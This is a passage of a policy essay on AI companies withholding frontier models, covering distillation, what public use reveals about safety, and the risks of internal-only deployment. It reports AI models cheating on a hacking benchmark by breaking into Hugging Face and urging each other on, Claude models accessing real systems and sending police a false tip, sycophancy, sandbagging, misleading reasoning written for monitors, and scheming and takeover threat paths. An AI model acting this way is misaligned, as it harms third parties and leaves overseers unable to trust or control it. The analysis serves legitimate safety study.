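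Tighter Chinese export controls would only partly help American companies that withhold their strongest models. Customers outside China would have fewer strong alternatives, so the American companies would lose fewer sales. But the followers they worry about most are in China, and export controls wouldn't stop those followers from learning from each other.

### The case for letting American companies distill too

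Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, opposes a crackdown on distillation. He said on 10 September that he would do "nothing" about Chinese companies' alleged copying. According to Sun Media's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), Tan regards frontier models as a kind of public good because their developers built them on public human knowledge, and he thinks a crackdown would damage the whole industry. He wants frontier companies to protect their advantage through pricing instead of regulation.

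High prices alone are unlikely to keep distillers away. At an assumed ten cents per exchange, the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost less than $3 million. A price high enough to deter a large company would drive away ordinary customers first. Tan also has an interest in cheap models, since 149 of the 196 startups in Y Combinator's latest group work on AI or machine learning.

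Many companies share his support for open models, though perhaps not his indifference to copying. A 24 July letter defending open weights had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that the United States should want a strong open ecosystem, not just a single leading model (Microsoft, 2026). Techdirt reported that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Since American AI companies disagree about whether to defend open models, they are unlikely to agree to withhold closed ones.

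Sequoia Capital would go further than Tan and give American developers a legal way to distill American models. At present they may train on a Chinese open model but not on the outputs of GPT or Claude. Sequoia proposes that frontier companies sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries, subject to audits and to limits on dangerous biological and hacking skills. The rights could be limited to models some way behind the frontier. Unlike Tan, who thinks nothing needs doing, Sequoia also wants stronger measures against foreign distillers. Like Tan, it invests in companies that would benefit.

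Sequoia would let buyers publish the models they train, and Chinese labs could then learn from those models. If the rights covered only models more than seven months old, the labs would gain little, because Chinese developers have usually caught up by then. But American buyers would be paying for a teacher roughly as good as the Chinese models they can already download. They might still pay to avoid depending on China, or because they fear hidden backdoors in its models. To offer a better teacher, frontier companies would have to license newer models and accept that Chinese labs will learn from what buyers publish.

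## Safety evidence lost when a model is not in public use

A company that withholds its best model from the public learns less about how the model behaves, whether it acts alone or together with its competitors. The public uses a model for purposes its developers never tried, complains when it goes wrong, and sometimes attacks it. A company can reproduce part of this in-house, but its employees are far fewer than its customers and tend to use the model in similar ways.

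### What a clean record shows

If a model has a probability p of failing each new user, the chance that n users see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. The table compares public use on that scale with use by a workforce of 3,000 and an early release to a million people.

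| People who used the model without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | People affected at that rate, out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 1,500 |
| 500 million | 1 in 167 million | 3 |

A model that never failed any of 3,000 employees could therefore still fail half a million customers.

Employees do use the models heavily. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Patel's figure from Aschenbrenner's letter that roughly a third of all Claude use is Anthropic's own. If each of 3,000 employees had 1,000 conversations with a model, that would make 3 million trials, and the rule of three would seem to put the failure rate below one in a million.

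But those trials aren't independent, because the same person tends to ask for the same sort of thing. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

effective n = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of people, m is the number of conversations each person has, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the 3 million conversations count as only about 30,000 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The company needs more people, because more conversations from each person can't raise the effective number above N/ρ, which is 30,000 here.

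Developers can partly make up for a small number of requests by estimating how close a model came to failing on each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a given request produces a harmful answer, even when the model usually refuses. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that the highest score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending that line predicts the highest probability of a harmful answer in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

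The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues studied attackers who didn't adapt to the model's replies. It can therefore help a company learn more from the kinds of request it already has, but it can't reveal kinds its testers never thought of.

### Why variety matters as much as number

If a failure affected only one group, made up of one in every 1,000 users, and harmed 1% of that group, it would harm 5,000 people among 500 million users. A workforce of 3,000 that mirrored the public would include three members of the group, and there would be a 97% chance that none of them were harmed. A real workforce doesn't mirror the public. It has no 14-year-olds, for example, so employees' own use provides no evidence of how the model treats them.

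The public also uses models in ways that are hard to simulate in testing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used OpenAI's reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted the user's data. That error became apparent only when the user ran the program and complained.

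Testing a model with single questions misses failures that develop over long conversations. One user asked for help making a girl cry, and ChatGPT went along with tactics that escalated over the conversation. In a milder case, it ended eight consecutive replies with the same unnecessary question, which a tester who grades one answer at a time would probably miss.

Public use also exposes a model to many more attackers than internal testing does. If each person who tries to get past a model's safeguards has a 0.1% chance of finding a new method, 50 hired testers have about a 5% chance of finding one. Ten thousand independent attackers are almost certain to find one, and whoever finds it can share it with the rest. Companies can't fully plan for these attacks, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations don't systematically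 list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Public use also shows how a model behaves when it has little reason to suspect a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, and in 0.12% of real conversations. A model that behaves well in tests may do so partly because it recognizes them.

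### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported outright delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

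OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

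This is good evidence that public use finds faults that internal testing misses, though the larger number of users alone doesn't explain it. The trial with real users also missed the problem, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. After full release, users posted examples publicly and described them as a fault. A specific test for sycophancy might have revealed the problem before release, and OpenAI has since added one.

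Serving the public also helped cause the sycophancy. A company that kept its models internal would have no thumbs-up ratings from millions of customers to train on. But it would still have employees who prefer agreeable answers, and a sycophantic research assistant could encourage them to pursue bad ideas for months before anyone noticed.

### Harms alleged in the lawsuits

More serious allegations took longer to emerge. In November 2025, seven lawsuits concerning six adults and one teenager claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, including some with no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). Florida filed the first state lawsuit in June 2026. Its attorney general accused OpenAI of ignoring internal and external safety warnings, PBS reported.

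On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and win users' trust, that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that it has sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and at times discouraged them from telling their parents or friends.

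OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the states doubt that the current version is safer.

These are allegations, and the number of tragedies among users can't prove or disprove them. At the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 people in a population of 500 million would die by suicide each year even without chatbots. The conversations themselves are stronger evidence, and families and prosecutors can present them in court because the users were talking to a public product.

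The states also argue that the harms were foreseeable. If they are right, OpenAI could have discovered the danger without millions of users, and public use mainly gave outsiders a way to prove it. But a company that knows about a fault may still need public pressure to fix it, and outsiders can't apply that pressure over a model they have never used.

### What outside researchers lose

Outsiders have continued to test ChatGPT since those events. The week before the October suits, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the protections in the teen version of ChatGPT didn't work as intended. The group could check OpenAI's assurances because the product was publicly available.

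Researchers can also study a public model without the company's private records. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, removed the last answer from each and had newer OpenAI models write a replacement. The failure rates in these answers were typically within a factor of about 2.4 of the rates in actual use, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. Using the public data, the team correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But the method requires sending the conversations to the model, so outsiders can't use it on a model that only the company can query.

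Outsiders still get some safety evidence when a company sells a model but hides its reasoning to prevent copying. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the automated grader in the WildChat experiment, the grader's typical error on misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Outsiders may therefore lose little if they only want to estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves.

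They probably lose more with agents that carry out long tasks, as O’Shei objected, because an agent's plan can go wrong well before the agent does anything destructive. A summary could still show this, but only if it keeps the sentence that reveals the problem.

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. Hidden traces are somewhat less useful to outsiders if models can manipulate them. But outsiders who see only summaries must also rely on the company's account of how well models can do this.

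A company could reduce this loss by letting vetted researchers examine a strictly limited number of traces, as long as it didn't choose only researchers it expected to be friendly. This would give rivals little to train on, because a safety researcher can learn a good deal from a few thousand traces, whereas the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges.

### The case for gradual release

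OpenAI has long responded to the limits of testing with iterative deployment. It releases a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer. Gradual release also gives people and governments time to adjust. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI still maintained that "real-world use helps us spot problems", particularly subtle ones such as changes in tone.

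The rule of three helps explain why the release should be gradual. Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000. If the company releases the model to 500 million people at once, the fault could harm 5,000 before anyone withdraws the model. If the company starts with a million people, it can expect about ten cases and is almost certain to have at least one. A gradual release still harms those users, and it works only if the company recognizes the cases, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of the GPT-4o update.

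Withholding models for a long time undermines this approach. If a company withholds several generations of models and then releases the latest, the public faces a much larger change at once, and what the company learned from its older public model is less relevant to the new one.

Patel would require 90 days of public release before a model is used to help build its successor, which he considers a more dangerous use, partly so that developers can improve alignment through experience with users. In his view, the problems a company must solve to make a model safe for the public are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with AI research. Monitors that can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, for example, can't be relied on to catch a group of AI agents secretly corrupting the training data of the next model.

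Patel is responding to people inside the companies who want to keep the strongest models internal. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some of the debate is about reserving future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which supports Patel's premise.

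His comparison works better for monitoring than for refusals. A model that a determined criminal could persuade to help build a bioweapon would be unsafe to release, but it might still be safe for a company's vetted researchers to use, because they are unlikely to ask for that help.

AdamYedidia finds Patel's essay convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free period of public use would provide much evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. The doubt seems justified. Public use can reveal that a model is unfit for AI research, but a chatbot that helps a billion people with letters and recipes never gets an opportunity to corrupt another model's training data, so its good behavior can't show that it is fit for that work. A model capable of deceiving its developers might also behave well until it had such an opportunity.

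### Who bears the risk

The main objection to learning from public use is that the failures harm the public. OpenAI learned useful things from the GPT-4o update because it gave bad advice to real people, most of whom hadn't thought of themselves as test subjects. If the lawsuits' claims are true, some users and their families suffered far worse harm from the failures the company has learned from.

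The strength of this objection depends on the harm. Flattery by a model is common, usually mild and quick to reverse, so gradual release is a good way to learn about it. A model that helps someone start an epidemic could do irreversible damage the first time, so no company could responsibly release it to gather evidence about that danger. For dangers of this kind, withholding the model or blocking some of its abilities therefore loses little useful evidence.

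### What can replace public use

Vetted testers can supply some of the missing evidence. They may provide better evidence about hacking than the public would, because a few hundred security professionals know what to try and how to report it. Anthropic's restricted Mythos models have had such testers since April 2026. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release. But both groups are selected, and they are unlikely to include many lonely teenagers or people in a mental health crisis.

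A company can also replay its customers' past conversations through an unreleased model. This suits a company that sells an older model while withholding a newer one, because it can keep collecting real conversations from the older model's users. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had the candidate model write the next answer, and counted the failures. When a type of failure later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

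GPT-5.1 had used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They found that their method would have revealed this before release. But they predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might fix.

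Across all 20 types of failure in GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted failure rates no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful where rates changed substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning.

Replaying old conversations has two limits. First, it can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones, and the company would need about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Second, people ask a stronger model to do different things. Someone who knows that the public model can't run a business won't have asked it to, so there is no such conversation to replay. This second limit matters more the longer a company withholds its best model and the further that model pulls ahead of the public one.

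Internal use fills part of that gap, because employees give the strongest models new and difficult work. It also uncovers serious failures. OpenAI has paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards and then described the problem publicly. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gave it credit for doing so. Employees can also interrupt a model, inspect its full reasoning and report a fault to the people who trained it.

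OpenAI's researchers have extended the replay method to this kind of work, using about 120,000 tasks that employees had given Codex, the company's programming agent. A second model imitated the agent's tools so that the model being tested couldn't damage real systems. When the second model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses, an AI judge picked the imitation as the real version 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing. For a model meant only for internal research, this kind of evidence may be more relevant than millions of public chats about subjects such as homework, but outsiders will see it only if the company publishes it.

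### What a student's record says about its teacher

A company that sells a small model distilled from a withheld one still gets a lot of public evidence about the small model. Whether that evidence also applies to the withheld model depends on which faults the two share.

The teacher's failure rate can be divided into two parts:

teacher's rate = shared failures + failures only the teacher has

Suppose the student completes a billion independent conversations without a failure. If the teacher makes the shared errors no more often than the student, the rule of three limits the teacher's rate of those errors to three in a billion. The student's record puts no limit on the teacher's other failures. The only evidence on those is the company's internal use, which counted as 30,000 trials in the earlier example and could not rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 10,000. The limit on the teacher's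 total failure rate is therefore also roughly 1 in 10,000, almost the same as it would be without the student's billion conversations.

There are good reasons to expect a teacher model to have failures that its student lacks. A student trained only on the teacher's answers won't directly learn a fault that never appears in them. The company also gives the student separate safety training before selling it. Some failures also require abilities that weaker models may lack. GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors in ways that weaker models may be unable to, so a weaker model's clean record on evasion would have been weak evidence about Astra.

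Failures in the student are more informative about the teacher than their absence. When a customer reports one, the company can send the same conversation to the teacher and see whether it makes the same mistake, so the public helps test the teacher without having access to it. Some failures won't recur in the teacher, because a smaller model also makes errors that a larger one avoids, but checking them takes little effort.

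Even closely related models can differ considerably. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 types of failure in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in the same series, and found that the rates of 11 types differed by a factor of at least 1.5. A large withheld teacher and its small student, which this comparison did not cover, could differ more.

Evidence from public use applies much better to the internal model when the company weakens its public model with filters instead of distillation. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so what customers discovered in Fable sessions that triggered no filter applied directly to Mythos. They could learn little, however, about the hacking and biology skills that the filters blocked. A company that cares about safety evidence therefore has a reason to prefer filters, even though a filtered model gives rivals more to copy.

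No published study seems to have compared the failure rates of a released student model and its withheld teacher. A company with both could replay a sample of the student's public conversations through the teacher, as OpenAI already does with successive models, and publish how often the two fail in the same way.

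## Risks of powerful models used only inside the company

A model that a company keeps off the market can still do harm, because the company's researchers still use it and its computers still run it. They may use it with fewer protections than a customer would get, including to build the next model.

### How internal use differs from public use

Writing in 2025, Stix and colleagues had little public information about internal deployment and presented much of their account as speculation. They expected internal models to differ from public ones in their safeguards, in who could use them, and in the work they did.

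A company's researchers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, in addition to the filtered models that customers get. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and bad behavior inside the company doesn't drive away customers, so the company has less reason to invest in strong protections for models used internally.

Later disclosures support this expectation. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but didn't run those filters on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. More broadly, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed."

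An agent used inside an AI company may also have much wider permissions than a customer's agent, which works on the customer's files. It may read secret research code, run experiments on huge computing clusters and change the software that will train its successor. In the extreme case, it could alter its own weights or the systems that monitor it. When Stix and colleagues wrote, good practice was for a human engineer to review all AI-written code, but they doubted that people could keep up as the volume grew.

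In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an unreleased model that brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

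### A misaligned model that shapes its successors

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Stix and colleagues call it scheming when a model does this covertly and strategically. Their first threat path starts with a scheming model that nobody has recognized:

1. The model behaves well in tests, so the company trusts it.
2. The company puts it to work on AI research, perhaps including research on safety.
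3. This work gives the model influence over the code, data and tests that produce the next model.
4. The next model is more capable and either shares the hidden aim or faces weaker oversight.
5. The cycle repeats until the developers can no longer correct the models or take back control.

An internal model can be dangerous even if the company never sells it. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a related case, in which an internal model helps build a stronger one that tries to take over after the company releases it. The catastrophe happens after the release, but the essay warns against concluding that safety work should focus on that stage. A company that delays a model's release to run more tests may already be using that model to build its successor.

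The second and third steps are already routine, because Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026. In its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a heavily used internal model might alter the results of safety research.

Evidence for the first step is much weaker. Anthropic didn't believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. But it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete its tasks. Such a model might sabotage an experiment to get a good score, which would harm research but is very different from following a plan that persists across generations of models. METR reached a more worrying conclusion in May after studying unreleased models at four companies. According to Wiblin, it found that models now had the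 means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment inside a company.

Even a small risk matters when it recurs with each model generation. Nobody knows how likely a model is to pass a hidden aim to the next generation without anyone noticing, but suppose, for illustration, that the chance were an independent 5% each time. The chance of this happening at least once in six generations would be 26%. At the recent pace of Fable releases, six generations would take about 15 months.

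### A company that gathers power unseen

The second path is possible even if the models are aligned. A company automates its research, and its internal models become far more capable than any model on sale. Governments and the public judge the company by its products, so they underestimate it. The company, or a few people who control it, can then use the hidden advantage to gain wealth and influence faster than other institutions can respond. Stix and colleagues warn that this could disrupt democratic government, either gradually or abruptly.

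*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power suddenly. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, and the paper describes how AI could remove that obstacle. Heads of government or military commanders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, and an army might then adopt them without knowing about it. A small group could also have exclusive use of superhuman AI abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

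Withholding a model contributes most directly to exclusive use. A developer could put a secret loyalty even into a model it sells to everyone, but outside researchers would then have a chance to find it.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company might hide rapid progress for fear that the government would nationalize it, particularly if officials realized that its models could be used to take power from them. The paper also says that official overseers would struggle to keep up without equally strong models. Even with access to the company's models, they might not want to rely on a system that could be sabotaging their work.

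Secrecy would be difficult at present. The essay acknowledges the objection that companies may need to interact with customers to train powerful models. Employees also talk, and in November more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic described them to Axios. But if AI systems did nearly all the research, far fewer people would know enough to raise the alarm.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, argued in June that Anthropic was already creating a dangerous imbalance. His posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), came just after the release of Fable 5, whose filters restrict help with building frontier AI. Howard objected that Anthropic still let its own staff use its top model for that work. He doesn't want AI research to slow down and would rather open it to everyone, but he thinks a leading company that calls for a slowdown should bar itself from using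 its best model to build frontier AI.

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, would give competitors access to a company's internal models so that no company could stay far ahead. This would reduce the danger of exclusive use, but it would also give rivals the access that keeping models internal is meant to deny them, so a company can't fully protect its lead and also reassure others that the lead will never become dangerous.

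No AI company is known to have followed this path, and a coup would require far more than a lead of a few months in a crowded market. The argument for worrying about it now is that the warning signs would appear inside the company first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious public case of an internal model causing harm happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on several models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the full safeguards it gives customers, but it tried to isolate them from the internet. Most of the trouble came from Internal Model 1, a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never intended to release.

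| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI didn't intend to give it |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees signs of both problems |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | With the service rebuilt, agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
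| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

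The agents behind the attack were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found no larger plan. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for answers on other companies' systems, though many already had the answer they needed and had wrongly concluded that the grader would require more. The hacking did not improve their scores.

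The first threat path assumes a model with a lasting hidden aim, but this shows that a model can do serious damage without one. The agents also influenced each other. One recognized that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorized and paused, then went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO" message. Others refused to take part, so a test of a single agent could have been misleading whether that agent took part or refused.

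The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored most internal coding work this way, but not these tests. The estimate is for the monitoring system OpenAI had in August, after studying the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

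A company has to remove some safeguards to find out how well a model can hack, since testers learn little from a model that refuses every task. The company can still monitor the agent and stop a run when it leaves its assigned task, without preventing it from attempting that task.

People also missed warnings. A team noticed unusual activity in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders handling the outage in July didn't know how extensively the agents were communicating. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to such warnings and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

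The incident also delayed OpenAI's research. The company locked away Internal Model 1's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company that keeps a model internal to protect its research lead can therefore lose part of that lead through an accident with the model.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests from its own records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cases. The search had missed some transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).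 An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, but the company found no further cases as serious.

In all four cases, Claude was told during the test that it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude was again running without its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. The January case went undiscovered for about seven months, even though Anthropic had a full record of it.

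The mistaken connection explains how Claude reached real systems but doesn't fully excuse its behavior. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports that view. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

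On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

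In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. It also reports that the disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

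Haiku 4.5 is a small model that anyone can buy, so this danger isn't limited to exceptionally powerful secret models. An ordinary model can also do something foolish during automated tests, which can run at enormous scale with nobody reading along.

### What employees told Axios

By November, the worry had shifted to stronger models. Mills's sources said in the Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted these models could be sold safely. They said the models had advanced quickly in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research, and that staff had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

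The sources described two technical problems. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model may get better at cheating, including by getting past safety restrictions. Second, companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced internal models reportedly sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

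Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to use frontier models only internally. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

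Mills's sources were anonymous, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. Without the test results, outsiders can't judge how common the deception is. But the account is consistent with what both companies had published over the previous four months about models cheating on tests and getting past restrictions. The account also makes internal-only use an odd remedy, because the employees complain that the models are hard to control inside the company.

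### Whether "unsafe for the public" means "unsafe for research"

On the day of the Axios report, Brinton argued in *If it's not safe for the public* that AI companies should use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel took a similar position a week later. He compared keeping an untrustworthy model for internal research to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice had called more generally in October for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as on public releases (Toh 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*).

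Patel accepts that a company should take time to test a model, and he would let it sell a filtered version, even one that refuses to help with frontier AI research. Under his rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos to build the next model only after Fable, the filtered version of Mythos, had been in public use for at least 90 days.

The reasoning is strong where the danger comes from the model's own aims. A misaligned model in a customer's chat window has few permissions, and the customer may notice bad behavior and complain. In an AI company's research systems, the same model has access to computing power and sensitive code, and it could influence every later model. AdamYedidia describes releasing to customers first as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. In the Axios report, Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the basic premise, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't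 make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility also "covers how we use models ourselves".

The argument is much weaker when the danger is a malicious user. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to build a biological weapon. Then 500 million public users would include 500 such people, while a workforce of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including at least one. If staff used the model without filters, the public filters would have to stop 99.9994% of malicious users for the expected number of successes to be the same in both groups. A company whose public filters fall well short of that could still reasonably let its staff use the model.

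Vetting should widen this difference, though not every insider is a carefully vetted employee. Anthropic's contractors held 133 million chats without its biological weapons filters, and an outsider had earlier gained access to Mythos Preview with a contractor's help. A foreign government might also recruit someone on the staff. One insider can also do more damage than one customer. Stix and colleagues mention the possibility that an employee secretly tampers with the training of future models so that they stay loyal to that person. Companies therefore need controls on their staff, but they don't need to make a model safe for half a billion members of the public before a researcher can use it.

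A public release is also weaker evidence about research use than Patel's rule suggests. OpenAI's customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol by the time of the Hugging Face attack, yet agents running on it reproduced one of the attack methods and copied private test data into a public dataset. The model had been acceptable for sale with safeguards but was dangerous in a test without them. A company that uses the unfiltered version for research has to test that version under research conditions, whatever the public version's record.

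Whether the argument applies therefore depends on why a company thinks a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because outsiders might use it for hacking, and that concern did not rule out letting vetted engineers use it under supervision. The employees who spoke to Axios in November described models that mislead the people monitoring them and resist control in internal tests. A company that withholds a model because it behaves this way has no good reason to let it build the next model.

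## What the public and governments can know about unreleased models

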